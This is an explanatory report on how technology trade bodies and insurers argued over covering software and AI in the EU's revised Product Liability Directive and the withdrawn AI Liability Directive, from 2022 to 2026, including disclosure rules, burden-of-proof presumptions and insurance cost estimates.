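# How the tech industry and insurers argued over software and AI in EU product liability, 2022–2026

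## The 1985 rules and the Commission's proposals of September 2022

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The European Union's basic rules date from 1985. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed replacing them with rules that explicitly mention software and artificial intelligence (AI). The same day, it proposed a second law to help people sue when someone's carelessness with an AI system has harmed them. Five Brussels trade bodies, representing technology companies, employers and insurers, opposed much of the package or tried to narrow it. The first proposal became law in 2024, and its rules apply from 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the second in 2025.

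### How the 1985 Directive works

The old law is the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), called "the 1985 Directive" below. (A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law.) Article 1 makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in his product, whether or not he was careless. Lawyers call this strict, or no-fault, liability. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that the defendant broke a duty of care. In the preamble, the Council called liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern production fairly.

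Although liability is strict, Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective when it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, what use one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. A phone is therefore defective if its battery catches fire, but not if it merely runs slowly. The damage must be death, personal injury, or harm to private property other than the product itself, and property claims are allowed only above a threshold of 500 ECU (now €500).

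Even if the claimant proves all that, the producer can avoid liability by proving one of six defences. Two matter most for software. The later-defect defence applies if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. The development-risk defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may choose not to allow this defence. The other four cover narrower situations, such as a defect caused by following mandatory public rules.

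The 1985 rules also set two time limits. The claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights lapse ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless she has already sued.

The later-defect defence and the ten-year limit both depend on when the product left the producer's hands. That makes sense for a ladder, but much less for a program that its developer rewrites every month.

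### Was software a "product"?

Article 2, as amended in 1999 (EUR-Lex), defines a product as "all movables", including those built into other things, and adds electricity. It does not mention software, and the text can be read as including or excluding it. Electricity is not a solid object either, yet it counts as a product. But the legislators included it by name, which suggests that other intangible things would have needed naming as well.

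Embedded software, meaning software built into a physical product, caused less difficulty. A car with a faulty braking program is a defective car, whoever wrote the code. Standalone software, such as an app or a program used over the internet, was harder to classify. If it was not a product, its developer was outside the 1985 Directive, and an injured user could rely only on national law.

The Commission had evaluated the Directive in 2018. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied the new proposal, the evaluation found the law effective overall but "legally unclear" in how it applied to software and to goods that need software to function. In the Council of the European Union's negotiating text, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the member states also accepted that new technologies had led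 to legal uncertainty, particularly over the meaning of "product".

The Commission considered three options for covering software. The narrowest would have covered only software and digital services that a physical product needs in order to operate. The second added standalone software that can itself cause harm, such as a medical smartphone app. The widest would also have let people claim compensation for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software. The proposal broadly follows the second option, and most of the later dispute was about whether to include standalone software.

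### The two proposals

The new Product Liability Directive (PLD) keeps the structure of the old one, including strict liability and the three things a claimant must prove. The European Commission presented four changes that bear on AI. AI systems and goods that contain AI count as products. Providers of software can be liable, as can providers of digital services that affect how a product works, such as navigation in a self-driving vehicle. Manufacturers are liable for changes they make after sale, including through updates and machine learning. Finally, courts may ease the claimant's burden of proof in complex cases. The Commission did not propose reversing the burden because it thought this would expose manufacturers to much higher risks and could hold back innovation.

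The AI Liability Directive (AILD) dealt with fault-based claims under national law rather than claims under the PLD. In a fault-based claim, the victim has to identify a wrongful act or omission and show that it caused the harm. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argued that the complexity and opacity of AI systems could make this prohibitively expensive or deter victims from claiming. It also appealed to business interests, citing a 2020 survey in which liability was the external obstacle named most often, by 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, and noting that several member states were considering their own liability rules.

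The remedy was modest. Courts could order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, the categories on which the EU's AI Act places its strictest duties. They could also apply a rebuttable presumption, which is a fact the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. If the victim showed that someone had breached a relevant obligation, and that a link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely, the court could presume that the breach caused the damage. A Commission guide republished as EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022) compares the two laws along these lines:

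| | New PLD | AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Strict liability for a defective product | Fault, under national law |
| Possible defendants | The manufacturer, or a business standing in for it | Anyone at fault: developer, provider or user of the AI |
| Possible claimants | Private individuals | Individuals, companies and other organisations |
| Damage | Death, injury, property damage, loss of data | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination and breach of privacy |

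If a delivery drone falls on a pedestrian and breaks her arm because its flight software misjudged the altitude, the drone is defective, and she can claim against the manufacturer under the PLD. She must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but it doesn't matter how carefully the manufacturer tested the drone. If the drone worked as designed but the delivery firm flew it in a gale, against the instructions, there is no defect and she has no claim under the PLD. She has to sue the delivery firm for its fault. The AILD would have made that fault claim easier to prove, and the Commission's own example was a drone operator who ignores the instructions. If the error was in a route-planning app that the firm had bought separately, a strict liability claim against the app's developer under the 1985 Directive would have depended on whether an app is a product, which was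 unsettled.

Consumer groups thought the split unfair. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that people would have better protection if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit-scoring system discriminated against them. The law would indeed have treated the two cases differently. The PLD does not cover discrimination, so the victim of a biased credit score would have had to prove fault, with or without the help of a presumption. The European Commission had already defended presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" available, and it planned a later review of whether strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, would be more suitable for some uses of AI.

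### Five trade bodies and one shared position

DigitalEurope represents technology companies and national technology associations, whose members sell both devices and software and would face strict liability for both. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US-based group of internet and technology companies. The main threats to its members were liability for standalone software and for goods that other traders sell on their marketplaces. BSA, also known as The Software Alliance, represents software companies that sell largely to other businesses and feared paying for harm that a customer was better placed to prevent. BusinessEurope is the confederation of national business federations, so it represented manufacturers in general, who faced wider liability and easier claims. Insurance Europe represents the national insurers' associations, whose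 members sell the policies that cover product liability claims and had built those policies around the 1985 rules.

Most of the industry groups had settled their positions before they saw a draft. BusinessEurope called the 1985 Directive "future-proof, technology-neutral and flexible" in *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022), its reply to the Commission's consultation that January. It wanted physical products to remain the basis of the law, with clearer guidance on embedded software. Its one substantive concession was that a business that substantially modifies a product should take over responsibility for its safety. CCIA Europe, answering the same consultation, argued that the Directive already applied to goods with embedded software and should not extend to standalone software. It saw "no real-world evidence" that the existing rules kept consumers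 from getting compensation for damage caused by digital products.

The insurers made a more practical version of the argument. Visser (2022), in *New liabilities*, a chapter of Insurance Europe's annual report, explained that general liability policies usually cover every risk of the insured business unless the policy expressly excludes it, and that products with new technologies were "no exception". If so, insurers were already covering digital goods without any change in the law. Marco Visser, who chaired the federation's working group on liability, warned that a lower standard of proof, more kinds of damage or fewer defences would lead insurers to reconsider what they offered, affecting both price and availability. That warning is plausible, but it doesn't apply to every part of the reform. If existing policies already paid for faulty embedded software, writing it into the law should have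 cost insurers little. The added exposure had to come from standalone software, new kinds of damage and easier proof.

Two days after the proposals came out, DigitalEurope's *New liability rules* (2022) again argued that the old Directive's thirty-odd years in force were a sign of strength and that "only very minimal updates are needed". DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, saw too little evidence for major changes and pointed out that there were very few AI lawsuits.

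That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a low number of lawsuits has more than one possible explanation. The old rules may have worked well and AI may rarely have hurt anyone, or victims may have been unable to work out whom to sue or to afford to prove their case, as the Commission complained. The Commission's consultation does not settle the matter, since respondents chose whether to take part. The Commission reported that 77% of all respondents thought technically complex products made it difficult for injured people to prove their claims. The figure was 95% among consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public, and 38% among businesses and industry organisations. A sizeable minority of the business and industry respondents therefore saw a problem for which CCIA Europe thought there was no evidence.

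The two sides were closer on software than they appeared in the press releases. Most respondents to the consultation wanted the Commission to clarify that software is a product, but most industry respondents preferred non-binding guidelines to new legislation. Because guidelines would not bind a court, a developer facing a claim could still have argued that its program was not a product, and a judge could have agreed.

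CCIA Europe's first reaction went furthest. Its *Product and AI Liability* (2022), published on the day of the proposals, called it wrong to treat software as a tangible product. Mathilde Adjutor, its policy manager, warned that developers risked liability for software bugs and for "software's potential impact on the mental health of users". Part of this overstates the danger. A claimant still has to show that a bug made the software unsafe and caused one of the listed kinds of damage. The proposal also covered only "medically recognised" harm to mental health, a limit that the Council of the European Union kept in its negotiating text. But the underlying worry had some basis, because under strict liability a developer who tested with great care and still missed a dangerous bug is as liable as a careless one.

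BSA was a partial exception. Its statement that day, BSA (2022), addressed only the AILD and welcomed the aim of aligning the proposal with the AI Act. BSA asked for a risk-based approach and a clearer division of responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that use it.

### From proposal to law

The PLD proposal needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. The governments' ambassadors settled the Council's position on 14 June 2023, without any debate, as CCIA Europe complained in *EU Product Liability* (2023). Parliament's committees on the internal market and on legal affairs adopted their position on 9 October 2023 and decided to open negotiations at once, without a prior vote of the full Parliament. CCIA Europe regretted that decision too, in *Revised Product Liability Rules Adopted by European Parliament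 Committees* (2023).

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then worked out a final text in closed talks called trilogues. They reached a deal on 14 December 2023, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The full Parliament approved it on 12 March 2024; the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the result as 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 10 October 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2024). Directive (EU) 2024/2853 entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

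The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. Michot and Kristensen point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) that the 1985 Directive continues to apply to anything sold earlier. The Directive's ten-year limit runs separately for each item, so courts could be deciding new claims under the old definition of "product" until late 2036.

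## Software, AI and updates: the arguments of 2023 and the final text

In early 2023 the trade bodies submitted detailed demands on the Commission's draft, and they agreed less than their first reactions had suggested. BSA and BusinessEurope wanted standalone software excluded from the PLD altogether. The insurers mainly wanted to know where its limits lay, and DigitalEurope kept its position vague.

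### What each body wanted left out

In March, BSA (2023) asked the legislators to exclude standalone software, especially software supplied "as a service", which runs on the supplier's servers and is used over the internet. BSA thought such programs were closer to services than to goods, and argued that customers use them in too many ways for a developer to be responsible for all of them. As a fallback, it wanted strict liability only for "abnormally dangerous activities" and AI left entirely to the AILD, under which victims would have had to prove fault. If the legislators had agreed to that, the withdrawal of the AILD in 2025 would have left people harmed by AI with only national fault rules.

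BSA also wanted the law to distinguish the developer of a program from its "deployer", the business that chooses the settings and puts it to use. An injured consumer would claim from the deployer, which could then recover the money from the developer under their contract. This makes sense if a hospital configures a working program badly. If the error is in the code, however, the hospital cannot see or fix it, and what it recovers depends on its contract with a supplier that may be as large as Microsoft or SAP, both BSA members. The European Parliament and Council of the EU did not adopt the idea. Their *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the developer liable to the injured person as a manufacturer, and no contract can limit that liability. As a small concession to small software firms, a manufacturer that builds their software into its product may agree not to reclaim compensation from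 them.

BSA's most unusual argument was about trade law. The World Trade Organization has one agreement for goods and another for services. According to BSA, the Commission had told trading partners for years that standalone software was not a good, which let member states defend local-content rules that promote European culture. Calling software a product in the PLD could make that position hard to maintain. A trading partner might well cite the PLD against the EU, but the Commission's draft called software a product only for the purposes of no-fault liability, and the final text keeps that limit.

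In its April 2023 paper, *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives*, BusinessEurope argued that the PLD should cover only physical products and the software embedded in them. If AI had to stay in the PLD, the federation wanted strict liability only for high-risk systems. It cited a Commission estimate that these make up about 5–15% of AI systems, so this would have excluded most AI from strict liability.

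BusinessEurope relied partly on *Krone*, a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice printed in a newspaper. The federation used it to support the Commission's plan to exclude pure information, such as source code. It also used it to argue that if a service falls outside the law in its non-digital form, a broad notion of "related services" should not bring the digital version within it. The judgment supports the first position much better than the second. A reader decides whether to act on a newspaper column, whereas a digital service can directly control a fridge's temperature. The Court was also interpreting the 1985 Directive, which the legislators were free to change.

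In *Key messages on the European Commission's proposal for a revision*, the insurers' federation Insurance Europe asked for provisions that clearly identified the products covered, and for the exclusion of products that other laws already dealt with. It did not ask the legislators to remove software. In *Creating a proportionate Product Liability Directive* (2023), DigitalEurope asked that any wider scope be "clear and proportionate" and that the test for a defect leave out anything beyond the manufacturer's control, requests that suited hardware makers as well as software makers.

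### The Commission's case for covering cloud software

The Commission had already answered much of this in February in its *Non-paper on digital elements of the proposal for a new PLD* (2023), an informal note to the national governments' negotiators. It compared cloud software to an aircraft. A defective plane is still a product even though passengers use it as part of a service, and the Commission wanted the same to apply to software used or supplied through a service.

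The Commission gave two examples of standalone software that can hurt people. In the first, medical software fails to alert a doctor to a patient's heart attack and the patient dies. In the second, a badly designed navigation app distracts a driver, who crashes. For the second example, the Commission cited a Florida lawsuit against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which the court had ruled that the app was a product.

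Neither example involves a faulty physical object, so limiting the law to embedded software could leave both victims without a strict liability claim against the developer. BusinessEurope had a partial answer to the first example. EU safety law already treats medical software as a product, which the federation attributed to the special nature of that sector. It's harder to see an answer to the second, because a driver distracted by an app on her phone is in the same danger as one distracted by the same program in the dashboard.

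The Commission deliberately left "software" undefined. It argued that a definition from the 1990s would have covered "computer programs" and missed phone apps and AI systems. DOT Europe, another Brussels association of internet companies, complained that the lack of a definition left the scope uncertain. It objected even more strongly to the Commission's reading of "related services", meaning digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions. The Commission's examples included cloud backup and the continuous supply of training data to a product that learns.

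The industry may have gained a little on related services. The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), includes recitals, which are numbered explanations that guide courts but create no rules of their own. Their examples of related services include live traffic data and voice assistants, but not backup or training data. The recitals also expressly exclude internet access. Since the list gives only examples, a court could still count a backup service as a related service.

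### From exclusion to limits

By October 2023 both Parliament and the Council had kept software in their versions of the law. On 9 October DOT Europe (2023) still had "reservations" about standalone software. A joint industry letter of 20 October, published as DigitalEurope's *Product Liability Directive* (2023), called for "more investigation" into the effects of strict liability on software developers but did not ask the negotiators to remove software.

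Six days later, eight associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, accepted that software was "set to be" part of the definition. Their joint statement, CCIA's *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), sought to limit the consequences. DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope and Insurance Europe did not sign it. The signatories still largely objected to including software. That November, CCIA Europe wrote in *Supporting innovation and maintaining liability balance* (2023) that removing all standalone software "would have been more effective".

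The first limit they sought was for the law to cover software only in proportion to how essential it is to the product that contains it. They attributed this to Parliament, but that stretches Parliament's wording. In its draft recital, Parliament described the risk of damage, rather than the law's coverage, as proportionate to the software's role. It also asked courts to consider the developer's original intent when a manufacturer put low-risk software into a product with higher safety expectations. In the same recital, Parliament still called software a product however the customer obtained it.

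In a working document of December 2023, the Council of the European Union circulated a compromise text that dropped even that milder wording. The accompanying comment was that the PLD is not risk-based legislation, because the damage has already happened. This is also a good answer to BusinessEurope's proposal on high-risk AI. Software that rarely hurts anyone will rarely cost its developer anything under the PLD, and when it does hurt someone, its risk category does not reduce the victim's loss.

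### Who is liable for an update, and for how long

Much of the new PLD's treatment of software depends on the manufacturer's control, which can continue long after the sale. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies a component, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

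BSA feared that "authorisation" would cover a developer that merely provided a connector for other companies' apps, and it wanted the law to require an instruction or explicit authorisation. The legislators kept the broader words but addressed the concern in a recital, under which making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid an add-on does not amount to consent. A television maker that presents a video app as part of its set is liable for defects in the app, even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website, but is not liable for an app that the buyer added without the maker's authorisation or consent.

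Control then limits the later-defect defence. Article 11(2) removes it if the defect comes from any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product.

The Commission's example of a self-learning robot shows how this works with the defence for undiscoverable defects. Suppose a manufacturer sells the robot in January 2027. The robot keeps adjusting its movements, and in 2030 it strikes its user. The manufacturer may argue that the dangerous behaviour did not exist in 2027. That argument fails because the manufacturer can still update the software that causes the behaviour.

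The manufacturer may argue instead that the algorithm was flawed from the start but nobody could have known. This was the defence the Commission had in mind, and under the new PLD it no longer depends only on what was discoverable on the day of sale. The manufacturer loses the defence if the most advanced knowledge accessible in 2029 would have revealed the flaw, even if its own engineers had not noticed it. The defence remains available if the flaw was still undiscoverable when the robot struck, except where a member state has removed it.

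The ten-year limit runs from January 2027, so the user's right to compensation ends in January 2037 unless she has sued by then. Routine updates don't change that date, but a substantial modification starts a new ten years. Product safety law defines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change counts only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The Commission's examples were software that changes how far a robot can move or how fast a motorbike can go. If the manufacturer extends the robot's reach with such software in 2031, the new period runs to 2041. Changes that the robot learns by itself can have the same effect.

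Insurance Europe had asked that only some kinds of update restart the period, while CCIA Europe wanted no update to restart it. The final text is closer to the insurers' request.

#### Would developers have to supply updates for ten years?

BSA argued that a ten-year liability period was far longer than most software lasts, and wanted the law to exclude versions that a developer no longer supports. The joint statement also wanted liability to end with the software's expected life. But BusinessEurope, another industry group, accepted ten years as the norm for ordinary claims.

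BSA's claim is wrong as a statement of law. The ten years limit how long people can claim compensation, and the final recitals state that the PLD imposes no obligation to provide updates. But BSA had a point about the incentives. A developer that stops issuing security fixes after four years can usually still issue them, so the product remains under its control. If an unpatched vulnerability leads to an injury in the seventh year, the lack of a fix may be the defect, and the developer can't rely on the later-defect defence.

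Parliament's draft recital would have helped developers because it tied continuing control to whether the manufacturer "decides to supply" updates. A company could arguably have ended its control by ending support. The Council's version, which became law, referred instead to the ability to supply updates.

The software's expected life is still only one of the things a court considers when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. A court could reasonably find that nobody expects security fixes for a nine-year-old game but that people do expect them for the software in a heating boiler. Developers therefore have some protection for old software, but no fixed cutoff date for liability.

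The tech associations also wanted developers to be liable only if users had installed available updates. Under the final law, a manufacturer that supplied a safety update is not liable for damage caused by the lack of that update if the owner never installed it. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the damage. A strict precondition would have gone further, because it could have defeated the claim of a pedestrian hit by a drone whose owner had ignored an update, even if the drone was already dangerous when it was sold. Under the new PLD, the owner's failure would not reduce what the manufacturer owes that pedestrian.

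### Security flaws as defects

The Commission's draft also allowed courts to consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. BSA wanted this removed. It argued that security teams constantly struggle against attackers, and that companies would delay products and updates for fear of unknown, perhaps unknowable, vulnerabilities. BusinessEurope preferred to leave the matter to contracts. The consumer would claim from the maker of the physical product, which would recover the cost from its suppliers. This would not help someone harmed by an app with no physical product attached.

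Insurance Europe objected that insurance is "by definition, not available for inevitable losses". It feared that insurers could not cover a manufacturer's liability if every vulnerability were a defect. Some vulnerabilities may be inevitable in complex software, but that doesn't make injuries from them inevitable, and most flaws never cause any. The federation's more serious objection was that it is difficult to price a risk that changes as attackers change their methods.

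By October the demand had narrowed. Under the joint statement, a security flaw would count as a defect only if it breached EU or national law. The final text comes close to this but does not adopt it. Courts must take account of safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. But the recitals mention a breach of such requirements only as an example of how a vulnerability can make a product defective, so a company that has followed every rule can still be held liable. Article 13 does not allow a third party's act to reduce the company's liability, even if a hacker did the actual harm. The defence for undiscoverable defects may, however, cover the unknowable vulnerability that BSA raised.

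### The adopted definition, and whether it covers chatbots

Article 4(1) now lists software as a product, alongside electricity, raw materials and the digital files that control machines such as 3D printers. Under the recitals, software counts as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

The first of two exclusions is for free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. BusinessEurope had asked for this exclusion to appear in an article as well as a recital, and Article 2(2) now contains it. A company that builds a volunteer's published code into a commercial product is liable for the code's defects, but the volunteer is not. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve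 the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The second exclusion is information, including e-books, media files and mere source code. BusinessEurope wanted to keep this part of *Krone*. It raises the question of whether the exclusion also covers the output of chatbots, which is mostly text.

The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that had drafted its own revision of the 1985 rules, took up that question in June 2026. Its *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* compared software with cars. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi buys a service from a company that uses one. For software, the Institute would ask who chose the program over other means, who decides when it runs, who enters the input and who checks the output. A lawyer who drafts a brief with generative AI is selling a service. With a companion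 chatbot, the consumer does all four things, so the Institute considers the chatbot "clearly" a product.

The Institute dealt with *Krone* by distinguishing text that a system displays from text that it generates. Suppose a social media user posts a home remedy for a skin disease and mistypes the treatment time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform only displays the post, that is information, as in a newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the Institute would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a chatbot's provider could escape liability for nearly everything the chatbot produces.

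The Institute called its test tentative, and the Court of Justice may adopt a different one. Social media feeds are harder to classify than chatbots, because a feed may be a service even when the platform wrote the software that selects the posts. The Institute drew an analogy with an older judgment, *Veedfald*, on a defective fluid that one hospital had made for use in another under the same authority. On that reasoning, a platform could be liable as the manufacturer of its own selection software, though the Institute doubted that the Court would extend the judgment to software so closely tied to a service.

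Even if a chatbot counts as a product, it is not defective merely because someone came to harm after using it. If a companion chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide, a national court will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that it never does so. The claimant will also have to show that the chatbot's output caused the injury, which is difficult when the user's own decision was the last step before it.

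## Disclosure and presumptions: the negotiations of autumn 2023

Someone hurt by a program rarely has access to its code, training data or logs, so she may be unable to show what went wrong. The Commission's draft addressed this in two articles, one on disclosure of evidence and one on the burden of proof. By October 2023 most of industry had stopped asking for software to be excluded from the draft and was mainly objecting to these two articles.

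### How the Commission wanted claims to work

A Council of the European Union negotiating table dated 18 October 2023 sets the Commission's draft beside the versions that Parliament and the national governments preferred. Under the Commission's draft, the injured person first had to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. It had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and could take measures to keep trade secrets confidential.

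The burden of proof stayed with the claimant, but the court would presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A court would presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, such as a glass bottle exploding in someone's hand. Once the claimant had established a defect, the court would also presume that it caused the damage if the damage was typical of that defect, as when a phone with a faulty battery burns its owner's leg.

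The court would also presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant showed that the product had contributed to the damage and that it was likely to have been defective or that a defect was likely to have caused the damage. The defendant could dispute the difficulty of proof and the likelihood, and could rebut any of the presumptions with its own evidence.

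### What industry wanted changed

BusinessEurope called the disclosure article "entirely unacceptable". It feared "fishing expeditions", in which a claimant demands masses of documents in the hope of finding something to sue over. It also warned against importing American discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other before trial. It pointed out that nothing in the draft stopped a claimant from obtaining a company's evidence and then dropping the case.

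BusinessEurope's redraft of the article would have required a claimant to show why the specific evidence she wanted was relevant, and limited disclosure to documents "readily" at the company's disposal. This would have prevented fishing expeditions, but also many legitimate requests, because a person who has never seen a robot's training records can't easily name the one she needs.

BusinessEurope also complained that the presumptions made companies "guilty until proven innocent". It wanted to limit the complexity rule, for example to severe damage and to products from which consumers may expect particularly high safety. These limits came partly from a judgment on pacemakers, in which the Court of Justice had allowed courts to treat a device as defective because others in its series were potentially faulty. Few consumer products are as dangerous as a failing pacemaker, so most people with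 complex claims would still have had to prove them in the ordinary way.

The insurers made more specific requests in Insurance Europe's *Key messages on the European Commission's proposal*. They wanted disclosure to be available only for claims above €500, and they wanted claimants to have to disclose evidence too when the court eased their burden of proof. The second request was reasonable, because a manufacturer may need evidence from the injured person to show that her medical condition has another cause. The federation's claim that a "hypothetical complaint" would be enough to shift the burden was less convincing, because the draft required the claimant to show, with relevant evidence, that a defect was likely.

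In the letter of 20 October, which DigitalEurope published, industry groups put the burden of proof and disclosure at the top of their demands. Insurance Europe's notice of the letter lists twelve signatories, including DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope, Insurance Europe itself, and associations of drug companies, medical device makers, appliance makers, retailers and chambers of commerce. They warned that companies would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of disclosure, and they asked for a reciprocal right to evidence from the claimant. BSA and CCIA Europe signed only the tech sector's statement of 26 October.

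They also objected to a change Parliament had made. Its committees had just adopted their position by 33 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*. Under that text, claimants in complex cases had to show only that a defect was "possible", where the Commission had written "likely". The letter said this lowered the threshold "to an absolute minimum". That is a fair description, because a defect is possible in almost any complicated machine.

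CCIA Europe asked in November for the opposite change, which would require the claimant to demonstrate both excessive complexity and a "substantial likelihood" of a defect. CCIA Europe's *Joint Industry Statement on PLD* (2023) had used the phrase "strong possibility" instead. CCIA Europe argued both times that complexity alone should not be enough, but it was not enough under any of the three drafts, so the November proposal would really have added only the word "substantial".

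### One injury under four wordings

Suppose a home robot has taught itself to clear the table, and its arm hits its owner and breaks her wrist. Nobody doubts that the arm caused the injury, but the robot may have learned a dangerous movement, or she may have leaned into a safe one too late for any robot to stop. The malfunction is therefore not obvious, and the robot broke no safety rule. The manufacturer discloses its logs and training records, but neither side's experts can explain the movement.

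She would probably lose under the usual standard of proof, since national courts often require a high degree of probability. Whether she would win under the complexity rule depends on its wording and the strength of her evidence. In the table, "likely" means more likely than not, and a "substantial" likelihood means about 75%. These meanings are assumptions, since none of the texts gives a figure, and courts may read the words differently.

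| Wording | What she must show, besides excessive difficulty | If a defect is 60% probable | If a defect is 30% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | The robot contributed to the injury, and a defect is likely | She wins | She loses |
| Parliament | It is possible that the robot contributed and that it is defective | She wins | She wins |
| CCIA Europe | A substantial likelihood of a defect | She loses | She loses |
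| Final Article 10(4) | A defect is likely | She wins | She loses |

"Wins" here means that the court presumes the defect and the manufacturer fails to rebut it. The manufacturer could, for instance, repeat the scene a thousand times and show that the robot always stops as quickly as anyone could expect. If it can't explain or reproduce the movement, though, the presumption will be very hard to rebut. BusinessEurope's complaint has some force here, because a manufacturer has little defence when nobody understands its machine. But the court presumes a defect only after the claimant shows that one is likely. Someone also has to bear the cost of an unexplained injury. The manufacturer chose to sell a robot that learns, and it can spread the cost over all its customers.

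The Commission's draft and the final text give the same results in the table, but they can differ when the facts are less clear. Suppose the owner wakes on the floor beside the robot with a broken wrist and no memory of the evening. The Commission's draft would have required her to prove that the robot contributed to the injury. Under the final text, if that is too difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect is a likely cause.

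If the manufacturer had withheld the logs, the court would have presumed the defect regardless of the percentages, and the manufacturer would have had to disprove it. The result would be the same under any of the institutions' three drafts or the final text.

### Why earlier claims had failed

Both sides relied on the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive. The evaluation found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016. Claimants had won 476 of them, or about 60%. It also reported that the parties settled 46% of disputes by direct negotiation and courts resolved only 32%. BusinessEurope cited the claimants' 60% success rate and the 32% of disputes resolved in court to argue that proof was not much of an obstacle.

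The reasons claims failed suggest otherwise. Courts rejected 102 claims because the claimant had not proved the defect and 67 because the claimant had not proved that it caused the damage. These two reasons accounted for 53% of all rejections, or about a fifth of all the claims the researchers found. No other named reason accounted for more than 7% of rejections.

BusinessEurope overstated this problem. It wrote that 40% of all cases failed because of difficulties with evidence, but that is roughly the share of claims that failed for any reason. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper by Bauer and Sisto (2023) for the think tank ECIPE, repeated BusinessEurope's figure.

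The evaluation only weakly supports either side's larger argument. The Commission warned that the data might be incomplete and "not fully reliable"; the French figures, for example, left out all first-instance judgments. The 60% figure also leaves out people who, for lack of proof, never sued or accepted a poor settlement.

The researchers found almost nothing on digital products. They found one case about lost data, in which a Bulgarian claimed about €800 over a faulty external hard disk but could not prove that the data had ever been on it. The Commission said it could not draw robust conclusions about new technologies.

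The evaluation shows that proof was hardest for complex products, above all medicines. BusinessEurope took this to mean that the problem was largely confined to the medical sector. It is at least as reasonable to expect the same problem with AI, because in both cases the claimant needs an expert to explain how the product works inside. This is an inference, since hardly anyone had yet tried to bring a claim over AI.

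### The 25% rise in premiums

Bauer and Sisto also wrote that the reform would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average, and attributed this to the Commission's "own (rough) estimates". The estimates come from a study of June 2022 for the Commission's impact assessment. Bauer and Sisto reproduce them, and they are separate figures for separate changes:

| Change | Estimated rise in premiums | Who would pay it |
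|---|---|---|
| Covering all standalone software | 15% | Software developers |
| Covering data loss and non-material harm | 2–3% | Software developers and hardware makers |
| Easing the burden of proof | 4% | Makers of software, hardware, connected consumer devices and medicines |
| Dropping the €500 threshold and lengthening the liability period | 3–4% | All industries covered |

For a software developer these add up to 24–26%, which is presumably where the 25% comes from. If so, the 25% is not an average for all companies, since a furniture maker would have faced only the last increase. The 15% is also the estimate for the widest option for covering software. The preferred option in the Commission's assessment was narrower, with an estimate of 10%, which brings the developer's total down to about 20%.

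Even the separate figures are rough. Bauer and Sisto stressed that the study had little data on liability insurance, and they thought its estimates were too low, partly because these left out digital services and companies that can't get cover at all. They may be right about that, but on these numbers easier proof was a small part of the cost. The study put a full reversal of the burden of proof at 6–8%, and for every industry, so it did not treat the Commission's presumptions as equivalent to one.

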